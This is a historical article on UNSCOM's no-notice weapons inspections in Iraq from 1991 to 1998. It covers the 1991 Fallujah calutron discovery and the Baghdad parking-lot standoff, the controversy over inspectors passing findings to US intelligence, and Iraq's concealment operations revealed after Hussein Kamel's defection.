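# UNSCOM's No-Notice Inspections in Iraq and the Inspector Espionage Controversy

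## UNSCOM's task, powers and staff

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), a body of weapons inspectors, in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Its job was to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do the same for Iraq's nuclear programme. Its inspectors had the right to search any site in Iraq without warning. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed them from the summer of 1991, and they left for the last time in December 1998. Early in 1999 the press reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership, and by the end of that year the Council had replaced UNSCOM with a new body.

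UNSCOM destroyed 48 Scud missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals for making them, according to a British defence ministry count cited in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* by Hatt (2001), who was a British member of the commission. He says this was more than the coalition's bombing destroyed during the war. But UNSCOM never told the Council that Iraq had nothing left.

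### The ceasefire terms

The Council set out the terms in *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April 1991 with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the related plants and laboratories. Inspectors would check the declaration at the sites Iraq had listed and at any others the commission chose. Iraq would then give up the chemical and biological items for destruction or removal, and would destroy the missiles itself while inspectors watched. It also had to promise never to acquire such weapons again and accept open-ended monitoring of that promise. The Council allowed 45 days for drawing up a plan and another 45 for forming the commission and handing over the weapons, but the work went on for more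 than seven years.

In return, Iraq would regain some or all of its trade, which the Council had cut off in August 1990, days after the invasion of Kuwait. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a compensation fund for the war's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto that agreement. The ban on selling goods to Iraq, which exempted medicine from the start and food soon after, had less definite terms for its removal. The Council would review it every two months and consider Iraq's general conduct as well as its disarmament.

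In *Iraq Disarmed* (2023), Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997, calls the result a "quasicontractual cease-fire" and denies that it was an agreement between Iraq and the UN. He places the link between arms and oil at the centre of the political drama of those years.

UNSCOM and Iraq also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, set out its position in a January 1999 report, which two ambassadors on the Council asked to have circulated (Türk and van Walsum, 1999, *Letter dated 27 January 1999*). He said that Iraq had to disclose everything, UNSCOM had to verify the disclosure, and banned items would then be destroyed under supervision. In August 1998 Iraq argued that UNSCOM had to declare the job done unless it could show that Iraq still held banned items. Butler replied that Iraq controlled the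 most basic information, so shifting the burden to UNSCOM would invite serious error. Iraq had made verification harder by secretly destroying large quantities of weapons with no inspector present. Under Iraq's standard, an empty building counted in its favour, but UNSCOM did not think it settled whether Iraq still held banned items.

### The right to search

Resolution 687 provided for inspections but did not specify what inspectors could do. UN officials set out the inspectors' powers in a letter of 6 May 1991 from the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, and Iraq's foreign minister accepted the terms in a letter of 17 May. The United Nations printed both letters in its *Juridical Yearbook*. Jonathan Tucker, who had served as an UNSCOM inspector in Iraq, wrote in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that Iraq first rejected the terms as an affront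 to its sovereignty and gave way only under heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of force.

The letters gave inspectors the legal immunities of UN experts and twelve specific rights. They could move around Iraq "without advance notice" and had "unimpeded access to any site or facility", above ground or below. They could copy any record, interview people, take photographs from the air and carry samples out of the country. Iraq had no right to delay the equipment they brought in, restrict their radio and satellite traffic or censor their mail, which made it hard for Iraq to know what else a team might be carrying. UNSCOM only had to announce the start of an inspection, identify the site, name the chief inspector and estimate the size of the team. The letters set no minimum interval between the announcement and the search, and none of the twelve clauses let Iraq withhold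 a room or a file on security grounds.

By August 1991 Iraq had denied a team entry to a site, and its soldiers had fired warning shots over inspectors' heads. The Council responded on 15 August by unanimously passing *Resolution 707* (1991), which condemned Iraq's violations and demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles that the inspectors wished to see. It also required Iraq to let UNSCOM fly planes and helicopters throughout the country and to stop moving, hiding or destroying relevant material, which made concealment a violation whatever a search found.

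On 11 October 1991, in *Security Council resolution 715* (1991), the Council approved plans for long-term monitoring of factories and laboratories that could serve both civilian and military ends. UNSCOM could still choose further places for inspection and overflight, and its monitors could visit any site, civilian or military, at any time. One speaker at the Council's meeting (*S/PV.3012*) denounced the plan as "a new type of occupation" and warned developing countries that they might be next. Iraq did not accept the resolution until late 1993. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, was sympathetic to UNSCOM but also described it as "the most intrusive verification regime ever devised".

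### No-notice inspection and managed access

A no-notice inspection is a search of a site without advance warning to the inspected party. In Tucker's account, an UNSCOM team studied a site map that analysts had drawn from overhead photographs, then set off by road or helicopter on a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts, known as minders, would not guess the target until the last moment. On arrival the inspectors usually told the workers to stay put while helicopters hovered over the perimeter to make sure nobody removed anything. Surprise was seldom complete. For sites far from Baghdad, Iraq insisted on fifteen hours' warning so that its air defences could stand down, and the most UNSCOM could do to hide the target was to declare a large block of airspace.

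Managed access means rules, agreed beforehand, that let inspectors check compliance while the inspected party protects unrelated secrets. Tucker argues that short warning forces a cheat to clean up in a hurry and leave traces, but that treaties states join by choice must weigh this gain against the host's legitimate need to protect its national security and business information. UNSCOM's founding documents contained no such balance, because the Council had imposed them on a defeated state. Later bargaining added two limits: entry rules for sensitive sites in 1996 and diplomats escorting inspectors at presidential sites in 1998.

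The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical arms worldwide, by contrast gives a state facing a challenge inspection by another member at least twelve hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry. The state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives there to let it inside the perimeter, and may negotiate what the team sees. Hatt describes the treaty as a set of compromises between stopping the spread of chemical weapons and protecting commercial interests.

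### People, aircraft and money

UNSCOM answered directly to the Security Council. Ekéus writes that this was unique in UN history, since such a body would normally come under the Secretary-General. Its 21 commissioners each came from a different country, and all five permanent members of the Council were represented. They met about twice a year to discuss policy, while the executive chairman ran operations from New York. A field office in Bahrain assembled and trained the teams, and a centre in Baghdad handled communications and monitoring. The IAEA carried out the nuclear inspections, but UNSCOM chose which undeclared sites to search, an arrangement that Tucker blames for turf battles between the two.

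Few of the inspectors were regular UN employees. Governments lent most of them, often from defence laboratories, for tours of two weeks or more, and teams ranged from three members to more than fifty. In its plan for UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, the United Nations (2000) acknowledged that UNSCOM had "relied mainly on staff seconded from and paid by national Governments". By the UN's count, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries served on the teams, and UNSCOM had sent more than 250 missions by the end of 1998.

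Seconded inspectors were government employees who served as UN experts for a fortnight and then returned to their jobs. Under the rules, they could neither seek nor accept instructions from any government. Tucker admired the way teams of different nationalities worked together, but still thought that national interests influenced many members, "if only unconsciously". Iraq also objected to the mix of nationalities. In January 1998, in a question printed in *Hansard* (1998), Lord Kennet asked the British government about Iraq's allegation that a new team of sixteen had nine Americans and five Britons. The technical work itself favoured recruits from a few countries, because most people who know how to build or detect the banned weapons work for the few states that have had them.

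UNSCOM was funded from outside the regular UN budget. It spent $25–30 million a year in cash, at first mainly from frozen Iraqi assets and, after 1996, from Iraqi oil sales under UN control. Governments lent or donated aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice that, or roughly two-thirds of UNSCOM's total resources. Until Germany provided military transport planes in August 1991, inspectors flew into Iraq on a leased Romanian airliner that Tucker calls "barely airworthy".

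### Where the information came from

UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but it needed to know where to look. Iraq had many thousands of buildings, warehouses and bunkers, and its first declarations were incomplete and misleading. UNSCOM sent copies of the declarations to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with the locations of suspect facilities that Iraq had left out. The Council had called on member states to help in this way, and Ekéus writes that UNSCOM, more than the IAEA, became the main recipient of their intelligence. Intelligence agencies were reluctant to share information at first because they feared exposing their sources and methods. Several governments overcame this fear because inspectors on the ground were the only means of eliminating Iraq's remaining weapons.

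Some of this help was decisive. In June 1991 a human source told an IAEA team that the large saucer-shaped objects in overhead pictures, which had baffled US analysts, were electromagnets for enriching uranium by a method most experts had forgotten. Other tips were wrong. A month later the United States reported undeclared Scuds at an Iraqi base, but the team that inspected it within 48 hours found decoys.

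Western suppliers also gave UNSCOM useful information. They reported that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, but the inspectors could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said the rest had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war. However, Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the media had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, far too big for clinics because it spoils soon after opening. This gave UNSCOM, without any spying, strong circumstantial evidence of a biological weapons programme before Iraq admitted to producing the agents.

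US officials showed satellite photographs only to the office of UNSCOM's chairman and to chief inspectors, and the commission's analysts could not keep them. The United States therefore lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, which began flying over Iraq in 1991. UNSCOM received the developed film, and a small Information Assessment Unit in New York compared it with inspection reports and trade data. By 1996, according to Tucker, that unit was choosing most of the sites for no-notice searches. He counts the plane among the commission's own assets, which he considers essential to its political independence. That independence was limited, however, because UNSCOM told the US government before each flight which places it wanted photographed.

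### Timeline, 1991–1999

- **3 April 1991:** The Security Council adopts Resolution 687. Iraq accepts, and the formal ceasefire takes effect on 11 April.
- **17 May 1991:** Iraq agrees to the letter setting out the inspectors' rights and immunities.
- **15 August 1991:** The Council demands unrestricted access in Resolution 707.
- **September 1991:** Iraq holds an IAEA team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days over documents from its nuclear weapons programme, as UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records.
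- **11 October 1991:** The Council approves long-term monitoring in Resolution 715.
- **August 1995:** Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defects to Jordan. Iraq then releases a large cache of documents, which lead UNSCOM to conclude that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years.
- **June 1996:** After Iraq declares five military sites off-limits, Ekéus and Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz agree on special entry rules for sensitive sites.
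- **February 1998:** The UN and Iraq sign a memorandum on inspecting eight presidential sites, which the Council then endorses; the text is in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*.
- **December 1998:** Inspections end.
- **1999:** The press reports the eavesdropping in January, and on 17 December the Council replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

### Four accounts of what went wrong

One explanation for why UNSCOM left Iraq with its work unfinished, despite its sweeping rights, is that Iraq had time to move whatever it was hiding because it learned of searches in advance, stalled teams at the gate and won concessions on access. A second is that US intelligence took over the inspections and used UNSCOM's access and equipment to listen to Iraq's leaders, which gave Iraq real grounds for keeping inspectors out. A third is that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself, because the palaces,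 guards and communications that interested the inspectors also kept him alive and in power. A fourth is that Iraq saw no reward for openness because it expected the sanctions to stay in place whatever it disclosed.

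## The case for surprise and the 1991 Baghdad parking-lot standoff

The view that advance warning defeated the inspections goes back to one week in June 1991, when inspectors still told Iraq where they were going. The IAEA normally checked nuclear material that governments had declared, and a country always knew which sites the agency would visit. Its director general, Hans Blix, kept this custom in Iraq, asking his teams to give at least 24 hours' notice, or 48 if they could. In *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000), an oral history for the UN and Yale University, David Kay, an American on the IAEA's staff who led three of the early missions, described how the custom broke down.

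### Abu Ghraib and Fallujah

In May 1991 the first IAEA team located most of the nuclear material the agency already knew about. It found no proof of a secret programme, but some of what it saw was suspicious. The inspector Leslie Thorne writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, there were signs that someone had damaged buildings further after the wartime bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere over them. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the team noticed an electrical load too large for that work.

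As the team was leaving, US satellites photographed Iraqi crews digging up large discs that they had buried near Tuwaitha just before the inspectors arrived. Kay attributed the discovery to luck, because one photo analyst remembered seeing the same odd shapes during the war at a different site that nobody had identified as nuclear. Washington would not let Kay's team show Iraq the pictures, and Kay understood that President George H. W. Bush had made that decision himself. So when the team reached Baghdad and asked for the buried objects, Iraqi officials could reply that they had no idea what it was talking about.

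According to the CNS's *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a digest of press reports on Iraq's programme, the team arrived on 22 June and asked to see the Abu Ghraib military camp, ten miles west of Baghdad. Guards turned it away on 23 June, while cranes, forklifts and trucks moved large crates inside, and again on 25 June. They let it in on 26 June, but the crates were gone. Blix recalled about half the team and left Kay with five or six people to keep trying.

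By then US satellites had tracked the crates to a base near Fallujah, about 30 miles west of Baghdad. Iraq had bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, so they planned while walking beside noisy roads. When the minders asked where the team would go next, Kay said it was going "toward" a base it had already visited, and counted on them not to notice the difference between "toward" and "to". On 28 June his driver followed the Iraqi escort past the real target, then crossed the grass median and reached the gate with no Iraqi official in sight.

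The guards still refused to let the team search the base. Its commander, who apparently did not know what the security forces had parked there, offered the inspectors a view from a water tower inside the fence. Ninety seconds into their video, dust rose behind the base as a convoy left by an exit too small to appear in the satellite pictures. Inspectors drove around to meet it and photographed the loads at close range while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Kay counted more than 85 vehicles. Thorne adds that some loads were uncovered and that several trucks had stalled in the rush.

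The discs were magnet poles for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, while a bomb needs a high concentration of the lighter uranium-235. A calutron vaporises a uranium compound, charges its atoms and fires them through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two kinds land in separate collectors. The process is slow and uses a lot of electricity, which fitted the electrical load at Tarmiya.

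The United States had used calutrons to make its first atomic bombs, then abandoned the machines for a more efficient method. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran Iraq's programme, told inspectors that he had chosen calutrons partly because no one would look for such an outdated technique. The standard export control lists also left out calutron parts, though they named parts for centrifuges, the more modern enrichment machines.

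The Security Council expressed "grave concern" the same day in a *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991). On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium. It still maintained that it had complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

### Kay's argument against giving notice

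Kay concluded from Abu Ghraib that a team was unlikely to find anything if it named its destination a day ahead. Iraq would move what it could and find a reason to close the site if it ran out of time. When inspectors arrived without notice, Iraqi officials had to decide what to do within minutes and in front of witnesses. At Fallujah their haste produced evidence, even though the guards never let the inspectors search the base.

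The two incidents come close to a controlled comparison. The same team looked for the same equipment twice within a week, and satellites had located it both times. When the inspectors gave notice, they saw crates from a distance and then an empty camp, but when they arrived unannounced, they photographed the magnets up close. The commander's mistake helped, but a day's warning would have given his superiors time to prevent it.

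Many professionals disagreed with Kay. When he returned to Vienna, IAEA inspectors told him that he had put their lives in danger, because other governments would now suspect them of planning surprise visits too. Officials of the US agency that carried out inspections under treaties with the Soviet Union also objected. Kay described arms control up to then as a "minuet" in which negotiators settled the hard questions beforehand, on the assumption that a state would not cheat at the places a treaty covered. One US–Soviet agreement even required inspectors to measure vehicles with a yardstick, since a tape measure might serve some other purpose. Kay thought he would have lost his job if he had come back from Fallujah with nothing.

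He also compared surprise inspections with the alternatives. After the First World War, he said, well over a thousand Allied inspectors worked in Germany but achieved little because they went only where the Germans told them. Bombing could destroy only what intelligence had already identified. At Al Atheer, a major Iraqi weapons site, a deception campaign made the main building look unfinished, so the coalition left it standing and bombed the cafeteria. Even Blix came to accept surprise inspections, and his plan for long-term monitoring in Iraq provided for unannounced visits.

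After its admissions in July, Iraq still denied that it had a weapons programme, and the inspectors had no document to prove otherwise. Kay thought the calutrons were enough proof, because highly enriched uranium in those quantities had only one purpose. Jaffar had also told him, late one night, how Iraq would have built a bomb if it had wanted to, in detail that Kay believed only someone who had done the work could know.

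### Into the archives

By September Iraq understood that inspectors could enter any building, so it had gathered its most damaging papers and was moving them between temporary stores. Jacques Baute, who joined the IAEA's Iraq team some months later, described how the agency found them in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the US government laboratory PNNL. He said a human source inside Iraq leaked one or two of the locations, and the tip reached the agency while the papers were still there. A Pentagon official gave The New York Times a slightly different account at the time, saying that a recent defector had identified the building and the room (*U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, 1991).

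Early on Monday 23 September, Kay led the team of 44 without warning into a building next to Baghdad's Al-Rashid Hotel. The inspectors found a large quantity of papers on Iraq's nuclear work, and Ekéus told the Council the same day that their first reading pointed to a weapons programme. An Iraqi liaison officer told the inspectors they could not remove anything, and guards blocked the exit. The Council's president, Jean-Bernard Mérimée of France, announced that he would demand the team's release with the documents, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Issues Statement Following Consultations on Iraqi Nuclear Weapons Inspection Question* (1991). Stars and Stripes reported in *Finds Iraq nuke plan* (1991) that Iraqi soldiers took the papers anyway and held the team for more than 12 hours.

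Iraq returned many of the papers overnight. UN officials reported that important pieces were missing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Deploys Missiles as Iraq Again Detains U.N. Inspectors* (1991).

On Tuesday 24 September the team went to another building, which Thorne identifies as the headquarters of Petrochemical 3, Iraq's nuclear-weapons programme. This time the inspectors filmed and copied the papers, loaded them into their vehicles and vowed not to leave without them. Iraqi officials ordered the team out and demanded all the film, videotape and documents. The inspectors refused, so about 60 armed men surrounded their six cars and one bus in the parking lot.

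### Four days in the parking lot

Kay carried a satellite telephone, still a rare and intimidating object in 1991, and set it up wherever his team stopped. At Fallujah he had threatened to call the Security Council from the gate. He reasoned that an inspector under fire had no real protection, apart from luck, unless the Council's member states knew about it. From the parking lot he called UN offices and news organisations, and television relayed the standoff around the world.

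That Tuesday the Council demanded that Iraq let the team go immediately and unconditionally, with every document it wanted. The United States announced that it was sending two battalions of Patriot air-defence missiles to Saudi Arabia, which Pentagon officials said would clear the way for more aircraft. Late the same day, Iraq gave way in a separate dispute with Washington over the inspectors' right to use their own helicopters. Iraq's UN ambassador said that the papers in the parking lot were only personnel records. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz denied that anyone was holding the team against its will and said that Kay wanted the documents "for CIA purposes".

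On Wednesday the number of guards rose to as many as 92. Kay told NBC by telephone that about 100 people with banners had gathered, and The Christian Science Monitor's *News Currents* quoted his impression of "a well-organized local organization". *Patriot forces begin leaving Germany for Saudi Arabia* (Stars and Stripes, 1991) reported that soldiers stopped the inspectors from sealing the documents. The inspectors held lotteries for calls home, played touch football and slept on the documents so nobody could remove them at night.

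On Thursday the Council accepted an Iraqi proposal to catalogue everything the team was taking. The two sides agreed on the details on Friday, according to Stars and Stripes' *Iraq agrees to free observers* (1991). The guards withdrew that night, and the team drove to its hotel at dawn on Saturday 28 September with the documents.

The Christian Science Monitor, in *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*, set out the terms:

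- UN and Iraqi staff would catalogue the paper documents together.
- The UN would copy the videotapes with Iraqi representatives present and give Iraq a set.
- The UN would develop the photographic film in Bahrain and tell Iraq what it showed.

Ekéus called these concessions modest, and the inspectors kept every page. Iraq also had an understandable interest in an agreed list, which would prevent later disputes about what the team had taken. But Iraq could see from the list exactly what the inspectors now knew. Kay said, when discussing suppliers' invoices, that Iraqi officials tended to admit only the amounts they thought the inspectors had already discovered. An inspector who held a different figure could confront them with it. The list made this method less effective for every document on it.

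### What the documents proved

The most important document was a secret progress report on an implosion weapon, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Iraqi scientists had been developing an initiator of polonium and beryllium, which releases a burst of neutrons to start the reaction at the right moment. They had also calculated how a simple implosion would behave and begun work on detonation and firing systems. None of this work has a role in a civilian power programme. Thorne also learned from organisation charts and payrolls in the same haul that the effort was large, well organised and well funded.

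Iraq's position changed within weeks. On 14 October it acknowledged research and studies on making a weapon, and on 21 October it admitted that it had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose. But it still held back, explaining that Al Atheer was to meet the needs of a weapons programme once the political decision had been taken, which implied that it had not yet been taken, according to the report of the seventh inspection, a UN Security Council document. The seventh team had given Iraq a list of questions on 12 October, and Iraq finished answering them during the eighth inspection in November. In its report, also a UN Security Council document, the eighth team described the answers as vague and general, especially on questions that arose from the secret progress reports.

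The papers proved that Iraq had been trying to design a nuclear weapon, which it had denied for five months. They did not show that it had a finished weapon or enough enriched uranium for one, and estimates of how close it had come varied widely. In that week's *New York Times*, one consultant thought Iraq might have exploded a fairly sophisticated device by 1993 or 1994. A year later, the *Los Angeles Times* cited some experts who thought it had been only months from a bomb.

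### The call to Washington

While Iraqi guards surrounded them, the inspectors reported their findings by satellite telephone to the US State Department. The following summer, the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* reported that the United Nations had "officially apologized" because the inspectors gave the information directly to the Americans. The article does not quote the apology or name the official who made it.

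Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, had already made the complaint in a letter to the Secretary-General, recorded by the UN Security Council as *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991). He accused Kay of serving a US policy hostile to Iraq and of working for US intelligence, citing remarks Ekéus had made to journalists in New York on 30 September. According to Hussein, Ekéus said that Kay had sent Washington important information about the Iraqi documents before the UN received it, that neither Ekéus nor the commission was happy about this, and that Washington now knew more than the UN did. Hussein wrote that Ekéus was also disturbed that Washington was passing Kay's information to the press.

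That is Iraq's summary of a critic's words, but other evidence supports parts of it. On Thursday 26 September, while the documents were still in the parking lot, US officials told *The New York Times* that the papers might include a master list of Iraq's foreign suppliers. One official said that some information or copies had reached the UN or the IAEA, so Washington may also have learned some of the contents through them.

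Hussein went much further in his letter. He said that Kay's team had broken down doors, climbed walls, opened employees' bags and private mail, and photographed their cars' number plates. He complained that 27 of the 44 inspectors were American. He also suggested that some inspectors had wanted to plant documents on 23 September to justify false accusations against Iraq.

The charge of planted evidence is the weakest in the letter. Hussein offered no proof, and he said Iraq recognised the documents its own officials had numbered on 23 September or listed in the inventory of 30 September. Twelve days later Iraq admitted it had studied how to make a weapon.

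His complaint about the employees' private lives is harder to dismiss. He said that the team had insisted on learning the names and family circumstances of people in the nuclear programme, and that this put their lives in danger. Ekéus had confirmed that the papers included personnel files identifying the key scientists, and said inspectors needed them to understand how the programme fitted together. That was a good reason to want the files, but a foreign intelligence service looking for defectors, or for people to threaten, would have wanted them just as much.

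Kay did not discuss the call to the State Department in his oral history, but he spoke openly about the broader exchange of information with governments. Before and after missions, he took his teams to a classified US–British facility in Bahrain, which he distinguished from UNSCOM's own base there. He said he did this on Ekéus's instructions, not as an American reporting to his government. He once insisted that the facility also brief a Russian member of his team whom he knew to be a KGB officer. He justified the visits by arguing that intelligence analysts working from photographs and intercepted messages got a strange picture of Iraq, and that their tips would not improve unless inspectors corrected it.

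In 1992 Kay and others insisted to the *Los Angeles Times* that the relationship with intelligence agencies was essentially one-way, apart from some technicians the agencies lent to the teams. By 2000 he was describing a cycle in which "they feed you, but you also feed them". His later account supports Iraq's claim that what inspectors saw went back to foreign governments. It does not show that Kay worked for the CIA, a charge the Council had rejected during the standoff.

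He defended himself partly by arguing that if intelligence means finding out what others are trying to hide, every team was gathering it, and Iraq had made that necessary by hiding things. He accepted other criticisms more readily. The teams' dependence on the United States and Britain troubled him, and he tried to get information from France and Russia as well. When US officials insisted on briefing IAEA staff at the American mission instead of the agency's own building, he called the symbolism "just awful". He also admitted that he had faxed his daily reports to New York as well as to Blix, and had continued after being told to stop.

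### What surprise needed, and what the call cost

Surprise let the inspectors reach the papers before Iraq could move them again, but it was not enough to get them out of the building. On Monday soldiers took the papers. The inspectors had learned from that by Tuesday, and they left with the documents on Saturday because they refused to give them up, the Security Council stayed united behind them, the world was watching, and the United States was visibly moving forces. There is no way to tell how much each of these contributed.

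Surprise also depended on someone telling the team where to go. Nine months later a UN official told The Washington Post, in *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), that he would send a team every week if he could, "but I don't know where to tell them to go". The Wisconsin Project's *The Iraqi Bomb* argued that the finds of June and September came while Iraq was still reeling from the war, and that Iraq had outwitted the inspectors for almost a year since then. The IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero instead said the searches were coming up empty because the teams had already found most of the nuclear programme. Ekéus disagreed, and their argument contributed to the later hunt for hidden documents.

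The need for speed does not justify the call to Washington. After Monday's seizure the inspectors had good reason to get their findings out of Baghdad before soldiers took the papers again, but Kay was already in touch with UN offices in New York and Geneva, and reporting to them would have preserved the information just as well. The call wasn't needed to keep intelligence agencies helpful either, because UNSCOM already sent teams to Bahrain to brief them after a mission. Calling the State Department from the parking lot let one government learn the findings, and decide what to tell the press, before the body that had sent the inspectors could.

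Iraq would have complained in any case. It had objected to inspectors from hostile countries since at least July, well before the call. But the call gave its complaints a factual basis, and because of the quarrel Blix told Kay after the September mission that he could not go back. In July 1992 Iraq barred a team from entering its Agriculture Ministry and called the two American leaders CIA agents. Ekéus settled the dispute by sending in Germans, Swiss, Swedes and Finns, while insisting that Americans would take part in later missions.

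## The case for pursuing concealment, 1995–1998

In June 1995 UNSCOM was close to closing two of its three files, on missiles and chemical weapons. Ekéus reported that month that he was confident Iraq "does not now have any significant proscribed capability" in either. He accepted that nobody could account for every item Iraq had ever owned, because war and Iraq's own secret destruction had removed too much of the evidence, and he proposed to settle the remaining questions through routine monitoring. Three years later, Iraq's foreign minister and two other officials quoted this passage to the Security Council in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998), complaining that UNSCOM had abandoned a reasonable standard.

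Biological weapons were the exception, as Iraq still denied ever having had a programme. But it had an unspoken bargain with UNSCOM that Tariq Aziz would disclose something if the June report was favourable enough. On 1 July Iraq admitted making biological agents on a large scale but insisted it had never put them into weapons. It also threatened to stop cooperating on 31 August unless the Council had moved towards lifting sanctions.

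### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

On 8 August Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within ten days Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. It then took inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm and handed over 150 crates of documents, which it said he had hidden there without the government's knowledge.

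The crates held drawings and manuals for making long-range missiles. Over the following months Iraq also admitted to work it had done while inspectors were visiting the same factories. It had test-flown a secret missile six times in early 1993, although it had told inspectors that the plants were working only on a permitted one. Later that year its engineers had begun copying the gyroscopes that guide Scuds. In its final report in January 1999, UNSCOM conceded that its earlier positive findings had generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

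UNSCOM did not think it had received everything from the farm. The manager said that officers of the Special Security Organization, one of the services closest to Saddam Hussein, had seized the farm ten days before the inspectors arrived. Overhead photographs showed that several shipping containers had left shortly before the handover, and Iraq never gave UNSCOM a credible explanation for them. The crates also contained nothing from the Ministry of Defence, which was odd for a collection about weapons. UNSCOM concluded that somebody had sorted the papers before handing them over.

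Kamel's defection set off the hunt for hidden weapons, but he also told UNSCOM that there were none left. Ekéus and Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA questioned him in Amman for about three hours on the evening of 22 August, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*. Democracy Now! reports that, in the transcript, Kamel claimed Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons after the war to hide the programmes from inspectors, but had kept the engineering details. The public did not learn of this until shortly before the 2003 invasion. Ekéus then told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel, because Iraq had never proved the destruction and because bacterial growth media were still missing.

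### From Al Atheer to the major's villa

In June 1996 UNSCOM set up a unit to investigate how Iraq had deceived the commission for four years and whether the deception was continuing. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, became its chief. Richard Butler, who replaced Ekéus as chairman in July 1997, continued the investigation with Charles Duelfer as his deputy. UNSCOM presented its reconstruction of the concealment in a briefing, apparently the one it gave the Council on 3 June 1998. *Iraq Concealment* (2008), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, contains the text.

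The reconstruction starts with a paper from the farm about Al Atheer, the plant where Iraq had worked on a nuclear weapon. In April 1991, the month the Council adopted Resolution 687, a "high-level committee" told the plant to remove evidence of its real work, send its documents to hiding places, alter its buildings, prepare a cover story and rehearse with mock inspections. UNSCOM attached great weight to the committee's role because Iraq was blaming the deception on Kamel alone. In 1998 Amir al-Saadi, an adviser to the Iraqi presidency, weakened Iraq's version by saying that a group of senior officials, which included Aziz but not Kamel, had been responsible for dealings with UNSCOM, and that concealing the biological programme had been a political decision.

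UNSCOM believed that the committee had first planned to surrender the least modern weapons and keep the rest. That plan failed in June, when inspectors photographed the calutron magnets at Fallujah. Iraq said in 1996 that Aziz took charge of a new committee two days later. Iraq then declared its uranium enrichment and began secretly destroying other hidden weapons. By UNSCOM's figures, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies also published, Iraq had held back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

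Iraq told UNSCOM about the destruction only in March 1992, after UNSCOM had said it had evidence of undeclared weapons. Iraq said it had kept no written or visual record because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". In April 1992 it showed inspectors the remains of what it called 45 chemical warheads, and they counted 43 nosecones. Iraq later admitted that it had planted about 25 of them. Only 20 of the warheads had been chemical, and the other 25 were biological weapons that Iraq was still hiding.

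The events at Al Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit, persuaded UNSCOM that some of the material had never reached the demolition sites. Iraq said that in July 1991 ten trucks had taken parts and tools for making Scud engines there, and that it had then blown them up. UNSCOM reviewed overhead photographs from that month and found more than 100 vehicles at the site in the first week. The vehicles stayed until 18 July, and the photographs showed no sign of demolition until 22 July. Iraq never explained the other vehicles. The photographs could not show what the vehicles carried, and UNSCOM claimed only that a much larger diversion was possible.

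UNSCOM had better evidence for a smaller concealment operation. Izzadin al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, told UNSCOM that in July 1991 his superiors had ordered him to take in a shipment of missile parts and production equipment. He hid it at his villa in Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. In March 1992, the month Iraq told UNSCOM that it had already destroyed such items, the Guard collected the shipment and moved it elsewhere. After other participants confirmed his account, Iraq acknowledged the diversion, blamed Hussein Kamel for it, and said it had destroyed the items later.

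UNSCOM searched government and security offices around Tikrit for records of the vehicles at Al Alam and found none, but it learned that convoys controlled by Special Security could pass the region's many checkpoints without papers. This explained how 100 vehicles could cross a heavily policed country without leaving any records. UNSCOM could also use this explanation whenever Iraq could not produce a record, even if the record had never existed.

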